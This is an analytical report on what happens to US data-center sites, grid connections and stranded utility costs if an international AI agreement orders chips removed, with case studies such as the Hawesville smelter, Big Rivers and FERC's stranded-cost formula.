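Cloud companies are the most promising tenants for a roomy site near a city. They can reuse the substation, generators, security and fiber, but most of the liquid-cooling equipment would go unused unless they buy new servers with cold plates. Air cooling also takes more power. The average data center in Donnellan and colleagues' survey draws 1.52 watts for each watt its computers use. At that rate, the 250 MW connection would support 164 MW of servers instead of 200 MW.

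Demand could probably fill more than a few sites, but not quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total US data-center capacity at 56 GW by the end of 2026. If half of that served ordinary computing and grew by 5% a year, the growth would take up 1.4 GW a year, or 14 converted sites of 100 MW each. Some companies would also replace old buildings, since 27% of the operators whom Donnellan and colleagues surveyed work in data centers more than 15 years old. But most tenants would be small. Only 24% of facilities in the Uptime Institute survey have 30 MW or more of server capacity, so an owner might have to divide the site among several companies.

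Storage suits remote sites better, because backups and archives tolerate delay. It uses the building well but needs little of the power. At 5 kW per rack, 1,500 racks would draw 7.5 MW, while the minimum delivery charge under the site's GS-5 contract is based on 212.5 MW. Storage companies might fill several buildings without reducing the stranded cost of the grid connection much.

### Scientific computing without AI chips

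Scientific computing is the closest technical match. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators install racks above 50 kW mainly for scientific computing and AI training. Large scientific machines often use cold plates too, so nearly everything at the example site could be reused.

Few such supercomputers exist without AI chips, though, and most of the largest new ones use GPUs or similar chips. Japan's Fugaku, one of the largest ever built without GPUs, draws about 30 MW, so filling the example site would take six or seven machines like it. National laboratories could probably fill only a few halls.

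The agreement might also restrict these machines. Scher and colleagues' definition of AI chips can include other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI, and they measure a cluster by its total computing capacity. Fugaku can perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ half-precision operations per second, about as many as 2,200 H100s. On a strict reading, it would be far above the limit of 16, and inspectors would have to monitor it.

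The same reading could cover a large hall of cloud servers, because recent server processors can also run AI models. An exemption for ordinary processors would be reasonable. Fugaku, a CPU-based supercomputer, has only about 70 H100-equivalents per MW, against roughly 1,000 at an AI site, so training a large model on it would be very inefficient. Without such an exemption, an owner should get a ruling before signing a tenant.

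### Mining, warehouses and factories

Cryptocurrency miners could move in quickly, as they did elsewhere after China banned mining in 2021. Their machines use chips built for one calculation, which can't train AI models, so inspectors could identify them easily. Miners also tolerate network delay. They can shut down during an outage, so they have little need for the generators or batteries, but they would use the grid connection and some of the transformers. Most would otherwise use cheap sheds or containers, so they wouldn't pay much for the building itself.

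Demand from Bitcoin miners is also limited. The Bitcoin network issues about 450 new coins a day regardless of how many machines are running, so each new site takes most of its income from other miners. A few emptied sites might attract miners when coins are expensive and power is cheap.

A warehouse could use the land, roads and shell, but almost nothing else. At an assumed rent of $8 per square foot a year, a building the size of Temple's Building A would earn $5.6 million. Meta estimated Building A's construction cost at $880 million in its filing. Demand for warehouses is large near cities, but the rent would cover only an eighth of the example site's minimum power charges.

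A factory might use more of the electricity, but it would need suitable ceilings, loading docks and drainage. The cooling plant could serve some industrial processes that run at similar temperatures. Most manufacturers that wanted the grid connection would probably build a new hall beside the old one.

### Moving servers out of monitored facilities

Under the draft, AI chips would preferably be kept apart from ordinary computers, which could create some demand for emptied sites. Owners of monitored facilities might move their other servers there and use the freed space for AI chips. This is an inference from Article V, and Scher and colleagues don't propose it.

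The example site could hold about 10 MW of ordinary servers, or 1,300 average racks, almost as it stands. Many cloud servers exchange data constantly with others nearby, so moving them to a remote AI campus could slow down their customers' software. The move would work best for a company with two sites in the same metropolitan area, where it adds little network delay.

The swap could also require two conversions. The space the ordinary servers vacate would usually be air-cooled, and the incoming AI chips would need liquid cooling. Uptime Institute expects liquid cooling to cost more to add at an existing site than at a new one. Monitoring a mixed facility might well be cheaper. Owners should treat displaced servers as a possible extra source of tenants, not as the basis for a reuse plan.

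### China's removal order and underused centers

China has already ordered some data centers to remove AI chips, though its aim was to replace foreign technology. According to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), regulators told state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who didn't know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

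The order removed hardware but didn't end the buildings' planned use, because they were to receive Chinese chips. Many of the affected projects probably had few chips to remove and could still change their designs. The case is therefore little help in finding a different use for a finished site.

Even this milder kind of order can leave a site unused. One project in northwestern China went on hold before construction began. Replacement chips are also scarce. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's advanced production lines can supply about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Udinmwen's *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (2026) reports that China also plans a $295 billion national network of data centers that would run mostly on domestic chips. That could make the shortage worse.

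China's existing AI data centers are better evidence of how hard it can be to find users. Huxiu reports that more than 500 were operating in June 2026. A government research institute found that customers used 37% of the chip-hours available in 2025 (1.4 billion of 3.8 billion). The server maker Inspur estimated average use at about 30%. TechRadar's earlier report, *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, cited claims that up to 80% of new capacity was idle.

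Cheap electricity was not enough to attract customers to some western data centers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* attributes their low use to network delay, too little fiber, a shortage of skilled staff and distance from customers. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, adds software incompatibility and poor scheduling. Location can matter as much as the price of power. Ulanqab, by contrast, has cheap power and is close to Beijing, and it has 12.5 GW of data centers operating or planned, according to Huxiu.

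These figures need some caution because Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. An underused center still has its chips, so its low use doesn't show what conversion would cost. Sixth Tone argues that idle centers could offer cloud computing and other services. Its example is a center in Zhengzhou that reportedly gave local companies free computing vouchers, which is a way to find customers for the existing machines without converting the building.

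Ericsson abandoned a data center in Vaudreuil-Dorion, Quebec, ten months after its construction in 2016. A US real estate company bought the building, but it was still mostly vacant in 2020, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. This happened without any treaty limiting the building's tenants or putting competing sites on the market, though one case can't establish how often data centers stay empty.

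### Converting mines and rebuilding in Temple

Several bitcoin miners, including Core Scientific, have begun turning mining sites into AI data centers. An AI tenant wants the land and power connection, but it usually needs new cooling, backup power and much stronger buildings. In the example site's budget, land, fiber and the operator's part of the substation are only about 10% of the $2.4 billion. A mining company that reused only these would still pay for most of a new data center, though it could avoid a long wait for power. These conversions are good evidence that power connections can be reused, but they don't show that an AI building would suit a less demanding tenant.

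Meta went further in Temple and demolished a data center before finishing it. DCD's *Meta resumes construction of Texas and Idaho data centers* reports that Meta stopped work in December 2022 while it redesigned its buildings for AI. Epoch AI's satellite images show a partly built data center in February 2023 and a cleared site by April. Construction of the new Building A began that September, and the first two buildings were running by December 2025, about 32 months after the demolition.

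Meta expected its new data-center design to cost 31% less than the old one and take half as long to build, according to DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*. With savings that large, a partly built shell could be worth less than the cleared land beneath it. But Meta was making room for denser equipment, and most new tenants at an emptied site would need less power per rack. Meta also kept its finished older data centers. Alan Duong, who led the redesign, told DCD that the company would keep finding ways to use them until the end of their lives.

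The new design may be more useful to owners than the demolition. Meta chose halls that could hold both liquid-cooled AI chips and air-cooled servers, partly because it couldn't predict how much AI equipment it would need. Duong said this flexibility cost a little more. If it added 2% to the example site's $2.15 billion construction cost, the owner would pay $43 million extra. If the flexibility would save $150 million on a conversion, it would be worth buying when the chance of needing to convert was above about 29%, ignoring interest. Few owners would put the chance of a removal order that high, but they might also want the flexibility in case demand for AI falls.

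## Other users for the power connection

Another company may want a data center's grid connection even when nobody wants the building. A large user that needs a new connection often waits years while the utility studies whether the grid can carry the load, orders equipment and builds. The review that PJM proposed in November 2026 would alone take a year. Pad-mounted transformers take more than a year to arrive, and the much larger ones in high-voltage substations usually take longer.

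The developer TeraWulf is planning two data-center campuses in Kentucky. The Muskie campus needs two new transmission lines and a substation (Tate, 2026, *KY Power will build new infrastructure to support TeraWulf data center project*). At Hawesville, TeraWulf bought an idle aluminum smelter, and state regulators have let it use the smelter's 482 MW connection (WEKU, 2026).

### What buyers pay for power

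Developers are moving into new markets to find grid power, according to Cushman & Wakefield. The Hawesville sale gives a rough idea of how much more they pay for land that has it. TeraWulf paid $200 million for about 750 acres, according to Metalnomist's *Century Hawesville Aluminum Smelter Sale Signals a Shift* (2026). Baxtel's *TeraWulf*, an industry directory entry, says the land came with a working substation.

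The price works out to $267,000 per acre, or $415,000 per MW. Assuming similar land without power costs $20,000 an acre, the land would account for $15 million and the power connection for most of the other $185 million. The old buildings probably added little to the price, because TeraWulf is spending $3.5–4.0 billion on new buildings and site works.

On that basis the connection was worth about $384,000 per MW, and the example site's 250 MW connection would be worth $96 million. That could well be more than the building is worth, since the earlier estimates for its shell were $19–95 million. But TeraWulf was buying a site for AI chips, and in July 2026 it leased the campus to the AI company Anthropic for 20 years. The owner of an emptied site could not sell to such a buyer.

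### Passing a connection on

In a grid connection, the customer owns the land and perhaps part of the substation, while the utility owns the lines. The right to draw a certain number of megawatts comes from the service contract, so a company that buys the land does not automatically get the power.

At Hawesville, the new contract took a little over six months:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2 | TeraWulf completes the purchase |
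| March 20 | It signs a service contract with two cooperatives, Big Rivers Electric and Kenergy |
| April 14 | Big Rivers files the contract with the state regulator |
| July | The regulator holds a public hearing in the county |
| August 21 | The regulator approves the contract |

Boling's *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (2026) gives the purchase date, and Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) gives the filing date.

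TeraWulf (2026) describes the terms of the 15-year contract in a plan it submitted to the state. TeraWulf pays for any transmission upgrades and for all the energy and capacity that Big Rivers buys for it on the wholesale market. It also pays more than $10 million a year for transmission and more than $16 million in extra charges. In a grid emergency, the utilities can cut TeraWulf's power before they cut power to rural customers.

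The collateral must cover twice TeraWulf's highest expected monthly bill, plus its capacity payments. TeraWulf expects a 3% local tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year, which implies bills of roughly $19 million a month and collateral of about $40 million. Dominion's GS-5 tariff would require up to $723 million for the same 482 MW. The lower figure is defensible because Big Rivers is not building power plants for the site, though its customers would still lose the $26 million a year if TeraWulf left and could not pay.

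The regulator found the protections adequate. A lawyer for an environmental group still worried that other customers would pay for regional transmission built to serve the site (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*).

A new user also needs a fresh engineering study, because an old connection may no longer be able to carry its original load. When Big Rivers wanted to idle its nearby Coleman coal plant in 2013, the regional grid operator, MISO, found that the smelter could draw a firm 482 MW only if Coleman stayed available. The smelter's owner had to pay to keep Coleman available until May 2014. By then, the owner had installed equipment that let the smelter ride through some interruptions. If power plants close after a consolidation, some emptied sites could lose usable capacity in the same way.

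An existing contract can give a connection a negative value. A factory that needs 100 MW would pay about $26 million a year in demand charges at the GS-5 prices assumed earlier. If it took over the example site's whole contract, it would pay the $44.7 million minimum. Over ten years, the difference has a present value of about $133 million, which is more than the $96 million the connection might be worth. The operator could still save money by paying the factory to take the contract, since keeping it would cost $314 million. But the operator may not be able to transfer it, because most of the tariffs RMI counted have no clause for transferring capacity.

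### Batteries and generators at the substation

A large battery could use the same substation, charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. The site's own backup batteries are poorly suited to this because they typically hold only minutes of supply.

Substation transformers can usually carry power in both directions, but the right to draw power does not include the right to send it back. The grid operator must study the reversed flow, and the owner may need new protective equipment. Since 2018, federal rules have offered a shortcut for batteries and generators that use spare capacity at an existing power plant's connection. That could help a data center only if it has its own grid-connected plant.

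A battery using the connection would probably earn little. For example, a 100 MW battery that stores 400 MWh might buy power at $30 per MWh, sell it at $70 and lose 15% of the energy. With one full cycle a day, it would earn about $5 million a year before the cost of the battery. If a mass closure of data centers changed the two prices to $25 and $45, it would earn $2.3 million. A gas plant or solar farm could also use the substation, but it would add supply just after the region had lost much of its demand.

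### When the queue shrinks

After a general removal order, most of the competition for connections would disappear along with the AI developers. The most a buyer should pay for a connection is roughly:

*up-front costs avoided + (yearly profit × years of waiting avoided)*

The table applies this to the example site, using invented figures and ignoring interest.

| Buyer | Costs avoided | Yearly profit | Wait avoided | Highest price |
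|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer today | $20 million | $30 million | 3 years | $110 million |
| Factory today | $20 million | $10 million | 3 years | $50 million |
| Factory after a mass departure | $20 million | $10 million | 1 year | $30 million |

The owner might get even less than $30 million. If twenty emptied sites were competing for three manufacturers, the manufacturers could bargain the price down to almost nothing.

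The wait might not shorten immediately, because grid planners have to redo their studies when projects drop out of the queue, as Heatmap points out. An existing connection could keep some of its value for a year or two, until planners finish the new studies. The effect would also vary by region. Wilden reported that the 191 GW of planned data-center capacity already at risk is mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, so cancellations there could free a great deal of grid capacity.

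Location matters even more once AI developers have gone. If other demand near a city is 10,000 MW and grows by 2% a year, it adds 200 MW a year and could absorb the example site's 250 MW in about 15 months, if the wires reach the right neighborhoods. The utility could then reuse much of its equipment even if the owner never found a buyer for the land. A rural area with 500 MW of demand growing by 1% a year would take almost 41 years to absorb the same amount, so its utility would need another very large user to avoid that wait.

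Heatmap calls aluminum and green steel promising users but argues that neither has a viable domestic market. That may be too pessimistic about aluminum, since Niemeyer reports that Century Aluminum has chosen Oklahoma for the first new US smelter since 1980. A smelter the size of Hawesville's would use nearly as much power as two example sites. If many AI operators left, cheaper electricity would help such projects, but a few smelters could not replace many gigawatts of AI demand.

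### Big Rivers after the smelters left

Big Rivers is a nonprofit cooperative that supplies three smaller cooperatives in western Kentucky. Until 2013 it served a load of about 1,500 MW, of which two aluminum smelters at Hawesville and Sebree used roughly 850 MW around the clock. Concentric Energy Advisors' *Focused Management Audit of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2015) gives the fullest account of what happened when the smelters left.

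The smelters' contracts let them leave with one year's notice if they were closing. They gave notice in August 2012 and January 2013, but Century, which came to own both, then negotiated a deal to keep them open with cheaper wholesale power. The smelters kept using the transmission lines, and Century agreed to pay for transmission, about $7.7 million a year at Hawesville. Big Rivers had no buyer for 850 MW of its generating capacity. Associated Press' *Big Rivers Closing Hawesville Plant* puts the lost revenue at $360 million a year.

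| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Two rate increases | $54.2 million a year approved in 2013 and $36.2 million in 2014, out of $144.9 million requested |
| Idling the 443 MW Coleman plant | About $20 million a year saved and 96 jobs lost |
| Postponing depreciation on two plants | $26 million a year left for later |
| Selling surplus energy | 5.4 million MWh in 2014, up from 2.2 million in 2013 |
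| A contract with three Nebraska buyers | 67 MW from 2018 to 2026, with an expected margin of $65 million |
| New local businesses | About 25 MW by early 2015 |

The energy sales averaged about 620 MW in 2014, nearly three-quarters of what the smelters had used, though a very cold winter had raised demand. Sales like these helped keep a second coal plant, Wilson, running, according to Coal Age's *Kentucky's Wilson Plant Will Continue to Run*.

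Capacity was much harder to sell at a good price. All of Wilson's 417 MW would have earned about $2.5 million for the year at the 2014–15 auction price of $16.75 per MW per day, and only $0.5 million at the next auction's price. Concentric also thought Big Rivers had lost sales because its price forecasts were too high. Owners of emptied sites could easily make the same mistake if they valued their connections at the prices AI developers used to pay.

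Other customers paid most of the remaining cost. Reserve funds covered the second rate increase at first, but the Associated Press (2014) reported that it would eventually add about $15 a month to the average household's bill. The Kentucky commission thought it unfair to charge customers for all of the excess capacity, so it left Coleman's depreciation out of rates. Big Rivers began recovering these postponed costs in 2021.

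At the end of 2025, $181.4 million was still outstanding, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for Annual Review* (2026). That total appears to include $81.5 million for another plant, Green. Big Rivers expects to clear the balance in about ten years, more than two decades after the smelters left. It may take longer, since the balance fell by only $6.5 million in 2025.

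No one found another use for Coleman. Big Rivers finished demolishing the plant in December 2025 and still has to close its ash ponds, at an estimated cost of $49 million. A replacement customer reduces stranded costs only if it covers the cost of serving it. Big Rivers gained a large new customer in 2023, when the steelmaker Nucor started taking power about nine years after the second smelter left. Nucor strengthened Big Rivers' finances, but Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill* reports that other customers covered millions of dollars of the mill's fuel costs.

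### Smelter sites sold for their power

The Hawesville connection fell idle in 2022, when Century shut the smelter and cut more than 600 jobs. Canary Media's *Loss of green smelter highlights Kentucky's need for clean electricity* reports that Century blamed energy costs and that computing is less sensitive to power prices than smelting. Big Rivers lost about $40 million of transmission revenue before it had a new contract. As a nonprofit, it could recover the money only from its other customers or by cutting costs.

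Finding a new user for the connection has therefore taken about four years, and the wait until the data center draws power is longer. Some of the new revenue will help pay off the costs from 2013 and 2014, because Big Rivers must put 60% of its margin above a set target towards them. If an agreement later emptied the campus, Big Rivers would lose the revenue from this connection again.

Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former US smelter sites. In April 2026 it was close to selling Massena East, in upstate New York, to the bitcoin miner NYDIG, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). Alcoa had closed the last smelting lines there in 2014, and another bitcoin miner began renting part of the site about four years later. Alcoa had to maintain whatever it could not rent out.

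These sales are good evidence that a power connection can outlast the industry it served. They are weaker evidence of the price an emptied AI site would get, because the buyers were computing companies buying during an AI boom. Bitcoin miners could still buy sites after an order to remove AI chips, but their demand is limited.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest case of a government ordering the removal of computers, and it moved faster than the 120 days in the draft AI agreement. Power companies in Sichuan, then China's second-largest mining province, reportedly cut off every mine at midnight on a Sunday in June, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). Inner Mongolia and Qinghai had also ordered their mines to close.

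The operators bore much of the immediate loss. Caixin Global's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes an operator named Ye who had mortgaged an apartment and borrowed from relatives to enter the business, then had to shut down a site with 2,000 cooling fans.

Some of the electricity probably found other users within days. Barrett (2021) reported in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* that hydropower was already in short supply. Power stations without good lines to other customers would have had more trouble finding buyers.

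Owners soon began advertising small hydropower stations on a secondhand-goods website, and prices fell. Borak, in *Hydropower plants go on sale in China amid mining crackdown*, attributed the sales to the loss of miners' demand. Yicai Global's *China Small Hydropower Plant Owners Want Out Due to Operational Issues* instead blamed problems that predated the ban. One seller had paid 80 million yuan for a 9 MW station in 2011 and earned just over 1 million yuan a year from the grid and local miners. That return of little more than 1% made the station a poor investment even with miners as customers. Each explanation could be true of different stations, and a government compensating plant owners after an AI agreement would have to separate losses caused by the agreement from those that predated it.

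Cheap power also drew bitcoin miners back after China banned them. China's share of world bitcoin mining fell to zero after the 2021 ban but had recovered to 14% by October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. AI chips would be easier to track than mining machines, but inspectors should probably still pay the closest attention to remote sites where power is cheap and no other user has taken over the connection.

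## Dividing the costs that remain

Exit fees, resale and new tenants recover only part of the costs that a removal order strands. Regulators and governments have to divide the rest. US regulators gained some experience with this in the 1990s, when utilities began losing customers to competing power suppliers.

### The Order 888 formula

In 1996, FERC's Order No. 888 made utilities open their transmission lines to competitors. Wholesale customers, such as town utilities that buy power to resell, could then leave a utility that had built power plants partly for them. FERC let the utility charge a departing customer a stranded cost obligation (SCO). The formula is still in force, in eCFR's *Recovery of stranded costs by public utilities and transmitting utilities*:

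*SCO = (RSE − CMVE) × L*

RSE, the revenue stream estimate, estimates what the customer would have paid each year if it had stayed. FERC uses the customer's average payments over the previous three years, minus the part for transmission, which the customer still pays separately. Petitioners wanted FERC to use forecasts of future costs instead, but FERC said in Order No. 888-A, its 1997 reply to objections, that forecasts would cause countless disputes and add little accuracy.

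The competitive market value estimate (CMVE) is the utility's estimate of what the released power is worth each year to other buyers. The utility would gain from a low estimate. A customer that distrusts it can substitute the price it pays its new supplier, if the new contract is equivalent and lasts at least as long as *L*. The customer can also sell the released power itself or look for a buyer.

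*L* is the number of years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep serving the customer, and the utility has to prove that expectation. If the contract has a notice clause, FERC presumes that the utility did not expect to serve the customer beyond the notice period. The Kentucky smelters had a one-year notice clause, so *L* would probably have been one year.

The formula includes a credit for resale because the utility still has its power plants and can sell their output. Without the credit, the utility could collect twice for the same capacity. Fuel costs largely cancel out because the new buyer's price covers the fuel used to supply it. A cap also limits recovery to fixed costs. Both revenue and market value must be calculated as present values.

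At the example site, the formula would apply most naturally to power plants. The site, running at 240 MW, would have paid $38.9 million a year in generation demand charges at the prices assumed earlier. The table compares two prices from PJM's past auctions, before discounting, assuming the utility can sell all 240 MW of capacity for the remaining ten years.

| Capacity price per MW per day | Owed under the formula | Minimum generation charges under GS-5 |
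|---|---|---|
| $325 | $104 million | $243 million |
| $28.92 | $364 million | $243 million |

The GS-5 charges fall if another customer takes over the capacity, but not if the utility sells it on the wholesale market. At the higher price, the utility would collect $52.8 million a year from the operator and the new buyers together, $13.9 million more than if the chips had stayed. At the lower price, it would be about $12 million a year short. A fixed exit fee is therefore more likely to be too small after a general order, when many utilities are selling capacity at once. Its advantage is that everyone knows the amount in advance.

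When a customer leaves, FERC's formula also fixes the amount the customer owes. Some petitioners wanted a "true-up", a regular correction for actual prices, but FERC thought a customer could not sensibly compare suppliers without knowing what it would owe.

The formula would not legally bind the example site, which buys its power at retail. FERC mostly leaves retail stranded costs to the states, and a federal appeals court upheld that choice (D.C. Circuit, 2000). Even for wholesale contracts signed after July 11, 1994, a utility can recover stranded costs only if the contract has an exit fee or a similar clause. FERC expected utilities to protect themselves from then on, roughly as they now do with large-load tariffs.

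Adapting the formula to data centers is also likely to produce errors. Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues (1998) argued that it gives inaccurate results when a town takes over a private utility's local wires, the main case in which FERC applies it to former retail customers.

### Departure charges in California and Nevada

California applies the same idea to households and businesses that switch to another supplier, often one run by their local government. Their old utility still has the power contracts and plants it acquired for them. These customers pay the difference between what that power costs and its market value, through a charge called the Power Charge Indifference Adjustment. Each customer pays only for commitments the utility made before the customer left.

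Suppose those commitments cost $600 million a year, their power is worth $450 million, and the customers responsible for them use 10 million MWh. Those customers would pay the $150 million difference, or $15 per MWh. If the power's value rises to $650 million, the charge becomes a credit of $5 per MWh. California recalculates the charge every year and corrects for past errors, the true-up that FERC rejected. Annual recalculation with corrections would suit an AI agreement better than a single forecast, because nobody could reliably predict power prices after a mass closure.

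But California's method of collection would not work for an emptied site. Customers who switch suppliers keep using electricity, so the state can charge them for each kilowatt-hour. At $15 per MWh, the charge for the example site would be $30 million a year while it was running, but only about $260,000 once it was emptied and drawing 2 MW. The charge for an emptied site would have to be a fixed yearly amount or a lump sum.

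Nevada charges departing customers a lump sum. Customers that use at least 1 MW on average can apply to buy power elsewhere, and the state commission sets what they must pay. The current statute, Nevada Legislature's *Providers of New Electric Resources*, requires the payments to be fair to both sides, but the departing customer bears any risk that the commission can identify but not quantify. Regulations that the Nevada Legislature publishes under the same title require the commission's staff to use a method that leaves the utility and its remaining customers no worse off.

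The statute also limits how much a departing customer benefits from growth elsewhere. If new demand would offset $50 million of the cost of a departure, and the departing customer accounts for 5% of the utility's load, that customer gets credit for only $2.5 million. An operator leaving a fast-growing city would therefore still owe a substantial amount, even if the utility could reuse its equipment within a year or two.

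Switch, a data-center company, first applied to leave the utility NV Energy in 2014, and the commission refused in 2015. One commissioner, Rebecca Wagner, dissented and would have let Switch leave for $27 million, according to the Las Vegas Sun. In December 2016, the commission voted 3–0 to let it leave for that amount (Associated Press, 2016). The fee, which Switch had tried to get reduced, was partly meant to cover investments NV Energy had made on the assumption that Switch would stay. MGM Resorts, the casino company, paid about $87 million to leave NV Energy in 2016.

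These fees are good evidence that a commission can set an exit fee for a large customer and collect it. But both companies chose to leave and expected to save money by doing so, whereas an operator that loses its chips has no such savings to pay the fee from.

### Was it prudent, and is it still useful?

Before letting a utility charge other customers for whatever the operator doesn't pay, state regulators usually ask whether the utility's investment was prudent. They judge this by what the utility knew or should have known at the time. Justice Louis Brandeis proposed this standard in a 1923 Supreme Court case about a telephone company in Missouri. He thought regulators should presume an investment was prudent unless someone showed otherwise.

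A substation built in 2027 for a customer with a signed contract would probably pass, even if the chips were removed under a treaty in 2031. A utility that ordered the same equipment after governments had published a list of sites to close would have a much weaker case.

Many states also ask whether the equipment is "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers now. A prudent investment can fail this test. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), two Pennsylvania utilities had spent money on four nuclear plants and later canceled them. The state commission found the spending prudent and let Duquesne recover about $35 million over ten years, but state law barred charges for plants that were not used and useful. The US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion because the utilities' overall rates were still adequate. It warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it switched between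 methods so that investors bore the losses from bad investments and never gained from good ones.

Regulators can also let a utility recover its money without earning a return on it. FERC did this after Jersey Central Power & Light spent $397 million on the Forked River nuclear plant in New Jersey and then canceled it. The utility could recover the money over 15 years but earn nothing on the unpaid balance. At a 7% discount rate, those payments are worth 61% of the original sum, so shareholders would bear 39% of the loss. In *Jersey Central Power & Light v. FERC* (1987), the appeals court sent the case back because FERC had not properly considered whether the utility could stay financially healthy on those terms.

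In Order No. 888-A, FERC rejected a similar reduction for departing customers. It distinguished an earlier case, *Town of Norwood*, in which it had denied a full return on a small closed reactor, partly because the owner no longer bore any operating risk. A utility that loses one customer still has to run its plants and sell the power. By this reasoning, an unused substation at an emptied site resembles the closed reactor, and its owner might fairly get a reduced return, while the shared power plants that served the site would still earn a full one. If a cloud company used half the site, regulators would have to decide whether a half-used substation is "useful", and they could reasonably disagree.

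### The case for each payer

The operator has the strongest link to the cost because it chose the site, signed the contracts and would have kept the profits. It is also in the best position to find a new tenant. Compensating it in full would encourage overbuilding. Suppose a site costs $2.4 billion and would be worth $2.6 billion with its chips and $800 million without them, and the chance of a removal order is 20%. The site's expected value is $2.24 billion, so a company bearing its own losses wouldn't build it, but one that expected full compensation would.

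But the operator built lawfully, and the order would be meant to protect everyone. A government that pays nothing also has little reason to avoid closing expensive sites. And operators might be unable to pay when many sites close at once, as the collateral figures showed.

Utility shareholders earn a return for taking risks, and they profit when a utility builds more. If they never share a loss, the utility has little reason to check whether a data center will still be there in 20 years. However, utilities generally have to serve customers who ask for power, and regulators did not set their returns with an AI treaty in mind. In 1997, FERC similarly said that existing rates did not compensate utilities for the risk of its own open-access order. Investors might also demand a higher return after sharing a loss, and an extra half a percentage point on a $10 billion rate base would cost customers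 $50 million a year.

Ratepayers are the easiest group to charge because the utility already bills them, and they may gain from cheaper power after the closure. But households near data centers did not ask for the substations and could not veto them. If the purpose of the order is national or global security, it is hard to explain why a family in northern Virginia should pay more for it than an equally rich family in Vermont. Electricity bills also take a larger share of income from poor households.

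National taxpayers pay for most other security measures, and federal income taxes take more account of ability to pay. Making the government pay would also give it a reason to choose sites that cost less to close. The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions the Takings Clause, which requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use, although courts don't treat every costly regulation as a taking.

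The main objection to compensating owners is that taxpayers would be rescuing some of the world's richest companies, which may have expected the order. A government could partly address this by valuing sites as they stood before negotiations began. It could also leave owners with a share of the loss and refuse compensation for anything built later.

All the treaty's members would benefit if it prevented a catastrophe, but countries with few data centers would get that benefit almost free unless costs were shared. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. A common fund could extend that bargain by sharing closure costs among members. It would be hard to negotiate because China would be reluctant to pay for Amazon's buildings, and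 each country would be tempted to inflate its claims or subsidize new sites at the others' expense.

A narrower fund might work. Each government would pay for sites it had failed to secure, and the Technical Body's members would share the cost when the Body asked a country to move chips out of sites that had passed every check. They would then have a reason to request only closures they thought worth paying for.

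### Spreading the cost with bonds

If customers have to pay for a stranded asset, a state can reduce the yearly cost through securitization. The legislature authorizes a charge that customers cannot avoid while they use the utility's wires. A special company sells bonds backed by that charge and gives the money to the utility. The utility then removes the asset from its rate base, and customers repay the bonds through their bills. This lowers the yearly cost because the charge is secure enough for the bonds to carry a low interest rate, while the utility's normal return includes a profit for shareholders.

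If customers repaid $1 billion in equal payments over 20 years, they would pay $94 million a year at 7% or $74 million a year at 4%. The lower rate would save them about $21 million a year, but they would still repay the full $1 billion.

Duke Energy used this method for Crystal River 3, a Florida nuclear reactor that it retired in 2013 after repairs to its containment building went wrong. The company sold $1.294 billion of bonds in June 2016, according to its annual report for that year. The bonds had interest rates of about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the last were due in 2036.

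Securitization also makes the decision very hard to reverse. States promise bondholders not to cut the charge, so before the bonds are sold, regulators need to decide whether the spending was prudent and how much of the loss shareholders will bear. The charge usually rises if the utility sells less electricity than expected. After a consolidation, a second round of closures would therefore leave fewer customers paying for the first.

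### A settlement for the example site

A settlement has to count each loss only once, and several of the earlier figures overlap. The operator's minimum payments are also the utility's income, so adding them to the utility's full loss would count the same money twice. If the site were leased, the fall in its value would already include any loss to the landlord, its lenders or the tenant under a residual value guarantee.

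The table assumes the operator owns the site and has a GS-5 contract. A cloud company uses half the site and pays for 125 MW, which makes the site worth $800 million if the halls are roomy enough. The operator keeps its full contracted capacity in case AI chips return. The utility sells the other 115 MW that the site used to draw, at an assumed average of $100 per MW per day. Amounts are present values at a 7% discount rate.

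As in the earlier valuation, the site was worth $1.5 billion just before the order, $470 million below its book value. The order then reduced its value by another $700 million.

On the power side, the cloud company's $32.3 million a year and the $4.2 million from resale fall $25.5 million short of the demand charges the running site would have paid. The operator's contract covers $12.5 million of that shortfall. The $65 million in local equipment costs still unrecovered when the contract ends has a present value of $33 million. In the table, the cloud company's continued use is assumed to cover half.

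Under the first division, the contracts stand and regulators let the utility recover all remaining costs from its customers. Under the second, national taxpayers pay 80% of the losses from the order that contracts don't cover. The operator and the utility's shareholders each bear the remaining 20% of the losses on their own assets. The shareholders would lose about as much if the utility recovered its money over six years without a return.

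| Part of the loss | Amount | Contracts stand | Taxpayers share the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in site value before the order | $470 million | Operator | Operator |
| Fall in site value caused by the order | $700 million | Operator | Taxpayers $560 million, operator $140 million |
| Power charges up to the contract minimum | $87 million | Operator | Operator |
| Power charges above the minimum | $91 million | Ratepayers | Taxpayers $73 million, shareholders $18 million |
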